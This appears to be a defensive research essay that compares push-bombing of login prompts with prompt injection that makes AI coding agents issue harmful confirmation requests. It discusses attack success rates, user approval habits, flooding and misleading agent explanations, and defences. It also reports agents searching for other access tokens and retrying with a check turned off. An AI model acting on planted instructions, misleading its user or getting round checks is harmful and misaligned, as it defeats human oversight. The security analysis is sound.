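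2. An attacker can cause the agent to request something harmful.
3. The user can't easily tell the harmful request from the harmless ones.

If all three hold, an attacker can sometimes get a real user to approve a harmful action.

The argument needs the premise that an attacker can cause a confirmation request, since otherwise the user has nothing harmful to approve. The other two premises, that users approve by routine and that harmful requests look like ordinary ones, are partly substitutes for each other. Someone who approves by routine will let a harmful request through even if one look would have revealed the problem, and someone who reads every request will still approve a harmful one if it looks like the rest. An objection to either of these two premises therefore weakens the argument without refuting it.

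### Do harmless requests train people to approve?

Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests. In an earlier post, Anthropic put the figure at 93% and described "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. If one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfectly attentive user could approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, but adds that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that people push back when a question seems worth their time. This is weak evidence at best, because people reject plans for many reasons unrelated to danger. A safe plan may still not be what the user had in mind, while a request to run the tests leaves little to disagree with.

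Experiments that include requests people ought to refuse provide better support. In the app-store study by Vance and colleagues, refusals of risky apps fell over three weeks, although the students saw fewer than five warnings per weekday. In Anthropic's experiment, paid testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as their sessions went on.

This risk shrinks as agents ask for confirmation less often. Claude Code's auto mode, now the default on several plans, replaces most confirmation requests with an automatic check, so its users no longer get the steady stream of harmless requests that would teach them to approve by habit. But when Anthropic announced the new default in August 2026, the mode was still optional for its enterprise customers and for people using Claude through other companies' cloud services.

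Users themselves also reduce the number of requests, in ways that help an attacker more. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched the requests off or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off. This looks a lot like exhaustion in push bombing, except that users are tired of ordinary requests rather than an attacker's, and they stop them by accepting all future ones in advance.

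### Prompt injection in place of the stolen password

In push bombing, an attacker enters a stolen password to make the login service send the user a prompt. With an AI agent, an attacker can trigger a confirmation request through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in text the agent reads. If the agent tries to follow those instructions and its program requires approval first, the user gets a confirmation request. The attacker doesn't need the user's password or phone number.

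Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* explains that prompt injection is hard to prevent because developers have no reliable way to mark which parts of a model's input are commands and which are only information.

A stolen password gives an attacker more control than planted text does. The attacker can trigger a prompt with every login attempt, at any hour, until someone changes the password or a limit stops the attempts. Planted text does nothing until an agent reads it, and even then the model may not follow it. But text planted in a popular place can reach many people's agents, while a password usually opens only one person's accounts. Planting text also doesn't require the attacker to steal anything first.

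Some designs rely on the user's approval where prompt injection could do the most damage. Help Net Security describes a rule of thumb from Meta, the "Agents Rule of Two", under which an agent may work without human approval if it does at most two of three things: see private data, read material from untrusted sources, and send information to the outside world. An agent that does all three needs a person to approve its actions. If that person approves by habit, the rule protects much less than it seems to.

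### The Trajectory Labs test

How often an agent follows planted instructions depends heavily on the product. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test two programming agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, in the versions publicly available on 17 July 2026. The testers used 72 prompt-injection scenarios, which they kept from Anthropic, and ran each one ten times, for 720 attempts. An attack counted as successful if it led to an action that would have irreversibly harmed the user outside the test, such as leaking sensitive data or committing financial fraud.

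| Product and mode | Model | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0% for each |
| Claude Code, all checks bypassed | Anthropic's latest models | 0.09% on average |
| Codex, Auto-review | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% |
| Codex, Full Access | GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, these percentages correspond to 42 successful attacks in Auto-review and 137 in Full Access.

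The test measured completed harmful actions, not whether an attacker could get users to approve them. Anthropic lists no mode in which a person approved each action, so the test can't show whether push bombing an agent would work.

It does give some evidence of whether an attacker can cause a harmful request. When an agent running without checks completes a harmful action, the same attempt would often have produced a confirmation request if the program had been set to require one. The rates without checks, 0.09% and 19.03%, are therefore a rough guide to how often a user would have seen a request. They may be too low, because an attack that failed at its last step could still have generated requests along the way, or too high, because programs allow some kinds of action without confirmation.

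The comparison favours Claude Code, which calls for some caution because Anthropic sells Claude Code, commissioned the test and published the results. Anthropic ran GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum reasoning effort and its own models at "high", and it noted that OpenAI had released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the results appeared. Trajectory Labs also used its own browser connection for both products, which left out the safeguards in the vendors' browser extensions. Anthropic says the results therefore measure the underlying models rather than all the protections a user might have in practice.

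The zeros are less informative about auto mode than they look, because Anthropic's models resisted nearly all of these attacks even with every check bypassed. That left auto mode almost nothing to catch. In Codex, by contrast, Auto-review cut successful attacks by more than two thirds.

Finding no successes in 720 attempts also does not rule out a small risk. If the attempts were independent, a true success rate of 0.4% would still produce no successes about one time in twenty. Ten runs of the same scenario probably resemble each other, so it is safer to count them as one attempt, which leaves 72. With 72 attempts, even a true rate of 4% would produce no successes about as often.

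Trajectory Labs had also optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so they were unseen attacks for every model in the test. A determined attacker would tailor attacks to the product the victim uses. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, reported that an outside security researcher, Johann Rehberger, claimed a success rate of about 80% for an attack on auto mode. That figure and Anthropic's zero can both be right, because Rehberger was describing a single attack by a specialist, while Anthropic tested a fixed set.

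Singh, Yang and Chen found much higher rates in a different test. They wrote malicious versions of "issues", the bug reports and requests that developers file on a software project, and gave them to Codex Desktop, Claude Code and a third programming tool, Cursor. According to Vaughan's (2026) summary of their results, *IssueTrojanBench*, 66.5% of the malicious issues got past every guardrail. Codex Desktop had the highest rate, at 79.2%. None of the refusals came from the guardrails in the programs surrounding the models.

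These rates aren't comparable with Trajectory Labs'. A developer who gives an agent an issue wants the agent to act on it, so the harmful text is the task itself. In a typical prompt injection, the harmful text is in material the agent consults while doing something else, so the model can at least compare it with the user's real request.

Even a low injection success rate can be enough for an attacker who reaches many agents. If 10,000 agents read the same planted text and every successful injection became a confirmation request, about nine users would see a harmful request at a rate of 0.09%, and about 1,900 would at 19.03%. An attacker can therefore cause harmful requests in the products tested, but the success rate varies by a factor of about 200 between them.

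### Can the user tell which request is harmful?

One objection to the analogy is that a confirmation request, unlike a login prompt, shows the action itself, so a user who reads and understands the command has a real chance of spotting the problem.

That chance depends on her reading it and knowing what each part does. In the first login experiment by Jubur and colleagues, only about a third of attacks failed even when the details on the phone were completely wrong. Commands are harder to judge than place names, and not everyone who uses a programming agent is a developer.

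A user knows what she asked for, so a crude attack's unrelated request should stand out. Other malicious requests are harder to spot because agents take odd steps even without an attacker. In one case adapted from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent that hit a login error started searching the computer's settings for other access tokens instead of asking what to do. In another, an agent that failed a check before releasing software tried again with the check turned off. Someone who has watched an agent do this sort of thing already has an innocent explanation for the next strange request, much as Tolbert and colleagues' students had one for duplicate login prompts.

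Reading each request carefully may not be enough either, because requests that seem harmless individually can cause harm together. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) summarises a year of tests in which the company's red team, staff who attack systems to find their weaknesses, tried to break into working agents. Some of the successful attacks used a chain of steps in which no single step clearly needed review, but the combined result did. This problem doesn't really arise with logins, because the attacker needs only one approval.

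The claim that users can't tell the difference is too general, because an expert who has time and sees a single plainly destructive command can tell. The claim is much more plausible when the user is busy, the command is unfamiliar, or the action makes sense only together with several others.

### Volume, timing and description

An attacker could try to get a request approved by sending many of them, by timing them carefully, or by using a misleading description. Each method exploits a different reason people accept requests.

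The tactic closest to push bombing is to send the user many confirmation requests and rely on exhaustion. Repeating the same request until the user gives in is rather poorly suited to agents. The target of push bombing can't stop a stranger's login attempts from triggering prompts, but an agent's user can close the session. A developer who gets the same strange request ten times will also probably conclude that the agent is broken. A large number of different requests is a more realistic danger. They wouldn't necessarily wear the user down, but they would leave less attention for each one, so the attack would rely more on habit than on exhaustion.

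An attacker who times a request well needs only one, placed among others that the user is approving by routine. Attackers targeting logins have to guess the right moment, but those targeting an agent hardly need to. The planted text takes effect while the agent is working, so the request arrives when a user who is following along is already approving others. If the user is away, the request may go unanswered.

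A misleading description confuses the user, who reads the request, thinks about it and approves an action that isn't what the description says. In a login attack, the attacker has to provide the false explanation, usually by phoning or messaging the user while posing as the help desk. An agent that has followed planted instructions can write the false explanation itself, and the user already trusts the agent enough to work with it.

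Anthropic's auto mode uses a classifier to check each action. Anthropic lets the classifier see the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent "can't talk the classifier into making a bad call". A person who approves actions by hand usually sees the explanation too, and may well rely on it more than on the command.

### Going around the user

An attacker who can steer an agent may prefer to avoid involving the user. Push bombers can't do this, because the login service won't open the account until the owner approves the login. Whether someone attacking an agent can do it depends on what triggers the agent's confirmation requests.

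Microsoft calls it a critical design mistake to let the model choose when a person should review an action, because an adversarial prompt can then bypass the review entirely. Claude Code avoids this problem by applying fixed rules outside the model, but users can loosen them. As of June 2026, about half of the active users of its command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without confirmation, and many of these rules are so broad that they allow nearly anything.

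Narrow rules can also fail. Help Net Security describes a flaw in Cursor that let an attacker use commands on the approved list to do harm. The list made the attack easier because Cursor ran those commands without asking.

This objection shows only that the argument from analogy may describe the harder route. The user's habits hardly matter unless the program reliably asks before dangerous actions, in which case an attacker has to win the user's approval or find a flaw in the program. So we should expect attacks on approval to become more important as the other routes close. This is roughly what happened with logins, where push bombing became worthwhile because MFA meant that a stolen password was no longer enough.

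### What the threat lists say

Catalogues of threats to AI agents already include this one, under several names. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025) lists 17 threats, two of which concern the person supervising the agent.

OWASP's entry "Overwhelming Human in the Loop" describes attackers who overload human reviewers with excessive requests, artificial time pressure or needless complexity until the reviewers rush their approvals. OWASP associates it mainly with systems of many cooperating agents, which can produce more decisions than any person could check. This is the volume attack, though in one of OWASP's scenarios the attacker also obscures important information.

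"Human Manipulation" covers attackers who use a person's trust in an agent to get them to do something harmful. In OWASP's scenarios, the user makes a fraudulent payment or follows a phishing link on the agent's advice. The agent isn't asking permission to act in these scenarios, so the threat is broader than misleading confirmation requests, but the user is confused in the same way.

OWASP (2025) also publishes a shorter top ten for agents, which lists "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation" ninth. OWASP summarises it as confident, polished explanations that misled people into approving harmful actions. Prompt injection has no entry of its own, but Help Net Security reports that OWASP connects it to six of the ten.

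Microsoft's taxonomy has included "human-in-the-loop bypass" since the first version, published in April 2025 and based largely on interviews and on working out what might go wrong. The June 2026 version draws on the red team's results. In those tests, the team exploited weaknesses in human review more consistently than any other weakness, and one of its methods was "consent fatigue".

This is the closest thing to field evidence for the whole argument, since the testers attacked real, deployed systems and did get approvals that way. It is hard to say how much it proves. Microsoft's category also includes manipulating whether the system asks for approval at all, and several attacks needed no human action after the user had started the agent. Microsoft doesn't say in its summary how many attacks depended on consent fatigue, how many requests they took, or whether the people approving were ordinary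 users unaware of the test.

An attack's inclusion in OWASP's list doesn't mean that criminals have used it. *Agentic AI* gives only generic scenarios for overwhelming human reviewers, though it names real incidents elsewhere. One is the destructive instruction that someone slipped into Amazon's programming assistant Q, which reached thousands of developers but failed to run as intended. OWASP's summary of its top ten gives named examples for several risks, but not for the exploitation of users' trust.

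Help Net Security reports that OWASP's 2026 review of agent security found flaws, vendor warnings or breaches for "nearly every" category of risk, whereas the previous year's edition had mostly described plausible threats. In March 2026, attackers put a backdoor into LiteLLM, a component of many agent systems, and people downloaded it nearly 47,000 times in three hours. But the article attributes none of the attacks it describes to a user who approved a harmful confirmation request.

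None of these works identifies a real incident in which an attacker used prompt injection to win a user's approval. Such incidents could easily go unnoticed, because a developer who approved a harmful command by habit may never find out, and the record would show a routine approval of a request that looked ordinary.

### Where the analogy fails

The login prompts in push bombing usually come to someone who isn't logging in, so users can simply deny any prompt for a login they didn't start. This rule is seldom wrong, and following it requires no knowledge of the attacker.

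An agent's user has no such rule, because she started the session herself and expects requests. Refusing whatever looks odd isn't a good substitute. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a developer always refuses it but also refuses the 5% of harmless ones that look strange. She will refuse about 50 harmless requests for every harmful one. After a few weeks of that, most people would reasonably start approving more of the requests that look strange.

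Refusing an agent's request can also delay the task the user wanted done, whereas denying a stranger's login takes a second and loses nothing. The delay depends partly on design. When Claude Code's automatic check blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and usually finds another way, so a mistaken block leads to a single retry, but when a person refuses without a comment, Claude Code stops and waits. A refusal by the user is therefore more disruptive than one by the automatic check, and the user has less time for each decision.

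Refusing a request doesn't remove its cause. After a refused login, the attacker still has the password, and an agent that has read planted text may still have it in the session and try something similar a few minutes later. A user who gets a strange login prompt knows to change the password, but one who refuses a strange command often can't tell whether the agent read something malicious, misunderstood her or went further than she asked, and these call for different responses.

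A user can ask an agent why it wants to run a command, which she can't do with a login prompt. If the agent has made an honest mistake, its explanation may be all she needs to catch it. After a prompt injection, the explanation is much less useful because it comes from the model that has just followed the attacker's instructions.

An attacker who plants text for AI agents to read is at an important disadvantage to one who push-bombs a login, because they often learn nothing unless an attack succeeds. A push-bomber sees at once whether an attempt worked, and can try again at night, switch to another employee or phone the target. The attacker who plants text can't easily adjust to how a particular user responds, which makes it difficult to pressure one person patiently and favours attacks that need a single careless approval from any of a large number of people.

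## How often people stop a dangerous agent request

An attacker may need only one careless approval. In August 2026, while announcing that auto mode would become the default, Anthropic published the most direct test of how often people give one. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a specially built test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary confirmation request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text on the screen had changed.

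The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous requests (13.6%) and approved the other 910. With this many people, chance would move the catch rate by only about two percentage points either way, so any serious reason to doubt it has to lie in the study's design.

### Who the testers were

The testers were paid to work in a borrowed environment rather than on their own projects, so they may have assumed that nothing in it mattered. Developers have more reason to read a command that would delete their own files, so they may catch more dangerous requests in real work than the testers did.

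The testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, though not on what. This tends to make people more careful, which would raise the catch rate. But a tester who thought the study was about coding speed might have hurried through the requests. The results don't show which effect was larger.

The testers' ability to read commands is also unclear. Anthropic calls them "professional testers" in the text of its article but "paid developers" in a chart caption, as quoted by Willison (2026). A professional software tester may not know what a shell command does. Anthropic describes the commands as "clearly dangerous" without giving examples, so readers can't judge how clear the danger would have been to the testers.

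Anthropic also does not report how often the testers refused ordinary requests. Someone who refused a few requests at random would catch some dangerous ones by luck. In normal use, people refuse about 3% of Claude Code's requests, so the testers probably did better than chance, but this compares different people doing different work.

Anthropic had an interest in showing that people rarely stop dangerous commands, because it was arguing for replacing most confirmation requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Willison still found the result believable. He wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection, but accepted that people who have to click "OK" every few steps won't behave safely.

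### Why the catch rate fell during a session

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. The drop looks like habituation, assuming the testers who saw the dangerous request late were otherwise similar to those who saw it early. Assigning its position at random would help ensure this, but Anthropic says only that the request came "partway through each session".

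Without random assignment, the catch rate could fall because the testers who reach the fiftieth request differ from those who don't. Someone who approves everything at a glance will get there sooner than someone who reads each command. Suppose 60% of testers are careful and always catch 25% of dangerous requests, while the other 40% are quick and always catch 5%. Early in a session, both groups see the dangerous request, and the overall catch rate is 17%. If only the quick testers get past fifty requests, the catch rate there is 5%, so the example matches both of Anthropic's figures without any tester becoming less careful.

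To rule this out, the researchers could compare testers who saw the dangerous request early with those who saw it late, counting only testers who got past fifty requests. Anthropic doesn't report such a comparison.

The 5% figure is also based on few refusals. If no part of the session had a catch rate above 17%, the late group can have included at most about 28% of the testers, because a larger late group would have brought the overall rate below 13.6%. That is at most about 300 people and 15 refusals, and the real numbers could be much smaller.

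Given the randomised app-store experiment by Vance and colleagues, habituation probably still explains some of the drop from 17% to 5%, but how much is unknown.

### Approval rates in everyday use

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of requests. In August the figure was 97%, so the share they refused fell by more than half. Anthropic doesn't explain how it calculated either number. Users may have become less careful, or the agent may have proposed fewer things they disliked. The two figures may also cover different groups of users.

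Neither figure shows how many dangerous requests people catch. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous, and users refuse 3% of the harmless ones because they would prefer a different approach. They would approve 96.9% of all requests if they also caught every dangerous one, and 97.0% if they caught none. Both round to the figure that Anthropic published.

There is some evidence that people let harmful actions through in real work too. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data, and had a model grade the harm. Of the flagged sessions that used manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, that the user had not explicitly requested. Many users have rules that let commands run without asking, so it isn't clear how many of these actions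 a person looked at. Anthropic also doesn't say how many harmful requests users refused, so the 6.3% can't be used to calculate how often users stop them.

### Experiments by other researchers

Independent experiments have found much higher catch rates. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. It proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group of 34 people had to approve or deny every action. They refused about 60% of the overreaching actions (142 of 238) and allowed 94% of the actions that the task required.

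Most of these actions were presumptuous rather than dangerous. Of the 34 people, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was travelling. Many people would be glad to have their flight confirmed, so it seems harsh to count that approval as a mistake. Excluding the phone call raises the refusal rate to 68%.

Yan also found that people weren't more careful when they got fewer requests. A second group of 44 people answered only ten requests, because an automated check had handled the other eight actions. They approved 46% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40% in the group that answered all eighteen. A third group of 35 people first set rules for four kinds of action, such as spending money, and mostly told the assistant to ask them each time. When it asked about an overreaching action, they approved 67% of the time.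 Eighteen requests in a few minutes may be too few for habituation to matter much, so we can't infer from these results how someone who answers a hundred a day would behave.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 80 unpaid volunteers judged twelve requests each, half of them malicious. Twenty of the volunteers saw each request in an ordinary form, with a short description of the action. They caught 45% of the malicious requests and approved the rest.

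Many of those approvals probably had little to do with carelessness. In one scenario, a user wants an auditor to receive only the totals from a set of invoices. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, which the agent then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so a person who sees only this request cannot know that the file contains data the user wanted to keep private.

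The other volunteers, in groups of 20, saw more information. Showing the exact details of the action reduced approvals of malicious requests to 43%. Adding the user's original instructions and a log of the agent's earlier steps reduced them to 33%. When the screen also connected those steps into a statement of what the action would do, approvals fell to 24%, though the difference between the last two groups could easily be chance. People took longer to decide when they had more to read, with a median of 16 seconds for the ordinary request, 39 with the log and 33 with the connected version.

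*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) covers far more decisions, made under less controlled conditions. It analysed more than 40,000 runs of a browser game in which players approved or denied a programming agent's commands under time pressure. The average player caught about 66% of the threats. Players caught every threat in 35% of cases, but in only 21% did they do so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. In another 7%, they approved everything.

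| Experiment | People | Share of requests they should have refused | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One request per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary request | 20 volunteers | 50% | 45% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people outside the software industry | 39% | 60% |
| Wauters | Players in over 40,000 runs | About 34% | 66% |

The most plausible reason for the gap is that bad requests were common in the three independent tests, and judging them was the participants' only task. Anthropic's testers had other work to do and saw one dangerous request among many harmless ones.

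The results for obvious threats support this. Wauters' players missed only 11.7% of plainly destructive commands, such as `rm -rf /`, which tries to delete everything on a computer. Anthropic's testers missed 86% of commands the company considered clearly dangerous. The commands may not have been equally obvious, and people who play a security game for fun probably know more about commands than most. But lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain all of such a large difference. Many people can probably recognise a destructive command when they look for one, but mostly don't look during ordinary work.

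Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare, and they recommend experiments that vary how often violations occur. None of the experiments discussed here did that, so we can only infer the effect of rarity by comparing quite different tests.

One independent experiment kept participants from expecting an attack, and its result is closer to Anthropic's. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with agents the researchers had secretly manipulated. Afterwards, they asked participants whether they had noticed anything unusual. Among those who had seen only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6% answered "yes" or "unsure". When an alert interrupted the work after suspicious output, the figure was still only 25%.

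These participants weren't deciding whether to approve a command, though, and some of the attacks were nearly invisible. In the hiring task, for instance, a hidden note in a résumé skewed the agent's ranking. The experiment supports the idea that people absorbed in a task overlook a manipulated agent, but its 8.6% and Anthropic's 13.6% measure different things.

### What developers do in their own work

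Developers describe similar habits. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports an August and September 2026 survey of 203 people who use programming agents. Of seven types of action, 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools.

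Some of this is sensible, since a request to run a familiar test doesn't need much study. It is more worrying that developers who carefully reviewed their agents' code weren't clearly more careful about approving actions. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved some type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the other developers. Reading the finished code wouldn't protect them from a command that had already sent a password to someone.

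Developers who knew about the risks weren't more cautious either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents. Something else, such as the kind of work they do, could explain both their awareness and their approvals, so the result doesn't show that learning about incidents makes people careless. All these answers are also self-reported, and Wu and colleagues did not intend the sample to be representative.

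*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, reports that how closely people watch an agent depends on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the agent, how much time they have and how tired they are. An attacker would therefore do best with a request that feels like part of a safe task.

Reports of actual problems point to failures that Anthropic's experiment didn't test. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including some of the same reports, a request gave too little information for a sound decision. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks like a routine installation command, but it runs whatever code is in the file. In most of these cases, then, the user saw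 either no request or one that looked harmless.

The best evidence on how the same people change over time comes from code review, where a person reads a proposed change before it becomes part of a project. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from agents. The reviewers' approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second half. They also left 22% fewer comments on the code in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first tenth.

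Yu and colleagues compared each reviewer with their own earlier reviews, so the increase can't come from careful people dropping out, as the fall in Anthropic's experiment might. Reviewers also didn't become more lenient in general, since approval of human-written code in the same projects fell. But the agents received updates during the study, and better code would deserve more approvals and need fewer comments. Reviewers still approved only about a third of the time, so they were not approving automatically. Code review is also a task in itself, unlike a confirmation request, which interrupts another task.

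### Compared with login prompts

Users accepted 5% of the push-bombing attacks in Duo's data, while Anthropic's testers approved 86% of dangerous requests. The two rates measure different things, so their ratio doesn't show that agents' users are seventeen times as easy to fool.

Duo's figure comes from real attacks on employees' accounts, where a mistake could harm the employee and the company. Anthropic's testers risked nothing of their own. Duo also counted whole attacks, many of which involved several prompts, while Anthropic counted single requests.

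The two figures also differ in what happens when nobody responds. An unanswered login prompt expires and keeps the attacker out, which was the most common way Duo's attackers failed. A confirmation request holds up the work until the user responds. If 80% of the people in Duo's data never saw the prompts, the 5% who accepted would be a quarter of those who did see them. For that share to reach 86%, about 94% of the targets must have missed every prompt. Unanswered prompts could therefore account for a good part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

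The login experiment by Jubur and colleagues is a closer comparison. The attacker logged in at the same moment as the participant, and the attack succeeded about 83% of the time, close to Anthropic's 86%. Both tests took place in an artificial setting, and in both the person was already expecting a request. The two numbers are probably this close by luck, but they suggest that timing explains much of the gap between Duo's 5% and Anthropic's 86%. People are more likely to approve a harmful request when it arrives in the middle of something they are doing, as an agent's requests nearly always do, so they aren't necessarily more careless with agents than with logins.

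An attacker who can get an agent to make a harmful request may therefore not need to repeat it. At Duo's rate, a push bomber would have to attack about 39 people for an 86% chance that at least one accepts. A single agent request would have the same chance of approval if users behaved like Anthropic's testers, and a 40% chance if they behaved like the people in Yan's experiment who answered every request.

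An attacker would gain little by waiting for the user to tire. According to Anthropic's figures, about 83% of testers approved a dangerous request that came early in the session, and about 95% approved one that came after fifty others. Waiting would raise the chance of approval by twelve percentage points at most, and the user might close the session before the request appeared.

The harder part for the attacker is getting the agent to make the request. In the earlier example of 10,000 agents, between about nine and 1,900 users would see a harmful request, depending on the agent. If users approved 86% of these requests, the attacker would succeed about eight times with the most resistant agent and 1,640 times with the least resistant. If they approved 40%, the attacker would succeed about four and 770 times. More careful users would therefore roughly halve the number of successful attacks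 with either agent, but the choice of agent matters much more.

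## Which login defences work for agents

The defences against push bombing all rely on facts about logins. Number matching works because the attacker and the victim are looking at different screens, and limits on prompts work because real users need only a few. A defence should also work for agents if the fact it relies on is true of their confirmation requests. If it isn't, copying the defence would give users more work without protecting them much.

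### What a code would prove

When an attacker tries to log in, the number appears on the attacker's screen, where the user can't see it. An agent's user started the session herself and sees everything in it, so if Claude Code displayed a number beside each command and asked her to type it, she could do that as easily for a harmful command as for a harmless one.

Typing the code would show that she had looked at the screen, and the pause might interrupt her habit of approving, but neither would show that the command serves the task she gave the agent. Typing codes would also take more of her time than it does at login. At a hundred requests a day and five seconds each, she would spend more than eight minutes a day on it, and the typing would probably become a habit too.

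Online payments are a better model. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites European rules that link a payment code to the amount and the payee. The payer must see both, and changing either makes the code invalid. If a customer approves €40 for a bookshop, the same code can't be used to pay €4,000 to someone else.

Kodathala and colleagues turn this into a test for agents. An approval protects the user only if a compromised agent can't produce it and it covers exactly the action the program then carries out. Typing "yes" in a chat where the agent can also write fails the first condition. A one-time code fails the second because it doesn't specify the action.

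If an agent asks to email a report to a colleague, the user's approval should cover only that file, address and message, and only once. If the agent then changes the address, the program should refuse to send the email until the user approves the new version. Kodathala and colleagues examined software that developers use to build agents and found that the action could change after approval in four of the eight cases they could measure. They did not test Claude Code, Codex or Cursor.

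Anthropic has a similar rule for when a Claude Code user approves, in conversation, an action that the automatic check has blocked. The user has to name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. To allow a force push, which can overwrite a project's shared history, she must say which branch. Her approval covers only that action unless she says it should keep applying.

### Who describes the action

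An approval for an exact action still doesn't help if the user misunderstands the action. Kodathala and colleagues therefore argue that trusted software, which the agent can't influence, should write the description of the action from the command.

In one test, 15 language models decided whether to approve an agent's actions. They refused 30% of the harmful actions when they saw only the agent's own description, and 98% when they saw a description written by trusted software. They also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test messages and files contained placeholder text. Without those refusals, the figure would have been 2%.

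No people took part, so the 98% doesn't predict how often a user would notice the problem. Kodathala and colleagues also simulated a user who believes whatever the agent writes. Attacks on this user succeeded 54% of the time with either description, because the agent's explanation still appeared beneath the trusted one. Removing the explanation cut the rate to 5%. The simulation assumes how the user behaves, but it gives designers a reason to show the agent's explanation less prominently, or not at all.

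Trusted software also has to describe a command's effect in terms the user understands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* criticises requests that show a command but not its effect on the user's files. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests telling users whether they can undo an action and giving stronger warnings when they can't. A developer who doesn't know what every part of a command does can still understand "this deletes 340 files and you have no backup".

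Better descriptions mainly prevent confusion. They do much less to prevent habitual approval, since a person who approves without reading won't notice an accurate description. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands even though the text was supposed to make the danger clear.

### Why counting requests is a weak defence

Limits on the number of prompts suit logins better than agents. Ten login prompts in ten minutes strongly suggest an attack, but an agent may send that many confirmation requests just because it is working quickly. Duo's default lockout after ten failures rarely affects a real user, whereas a limit of ten requests a day would stop many agents before midday.

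Some limit on waiting requests still makes sense, because no task requires a user to answer 20 questions at once. Kodathala and colleagues found no such limit in any of the seven products where they could measure it. In five of them, an agent could produce 20 waiting requests in a single turn. Their own design allows one waiting request per session and locks the agent out after three refusals.

In their simulation, attacks that flooded the user with requests always succeeded when there was no limit on requests. Adding a limit lowered the success rate to between 45% and 60%. The exact figures depend on how often the simulated user overlooks things, which the researchers had to assume. A limit probably helps even less in ordinary work, where one request may be enough for an attack to succeed.

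Designers can also reduce the number of ordinary approval requests. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products, including the programming agent Devin, that ask users to approve a plan instead of every step. But a plan can't include planted instructions that the agent hasn't read yet, so the program still needs a way to stop actions that depart from the plan.

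A repeated request for something the user has already refused is a better warning sign than a large number of requests. Users refuse about 3% of Claude Code's requests. If refusals were independent, a user would refuse all three requests in a set of three about once in 37,000 sets. In practice refusals cluster, because an agent that misunderstands its task may propose several bad actions in a row, but even then the user has a good reason to stop and check what the agent is doing.

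An agent's repeated requests can be hard for a program to recognise. The login prompts in push bombing are nearly identical, so a service can count them. An agent can ask for the same result through a different command, and *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to look for other routes after a refusal. The program therefore has to compare the commands' effects, such as deleting the same database, as well as their wording.

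After its automatic checks refuse several actions, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. OpenAI instead stops the agent's run (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). Stopping is safer if the user tends to approve by habit. If the program does ask the user, the request should at least show that several of the agent's actions were just blocked, so that it doesn't look like any other request.

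### When a refusal should stop the session

When a user refuses a login prompt she didn't cause, the service can treat the refusal as a sign that someone probably has her password. An agent's request can be a similar warning sign if it has nothing to do with the task. If a developer asks for a change to a web page's colours and the agent asks to upload a password file, the agent may have read planted instructions.

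An unrelated request from an agent is a weaker clue to an attack than an unexpected login prompt, because agents also stray without an attacker. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than they were asked. Suppose an agent makes an unrelated request on its own in one session in 100, and because of planted text in one session in 1,000. Only about one in eleven of these requests would come from an attacker, but that is still often enough to justify a few minutes of checking.

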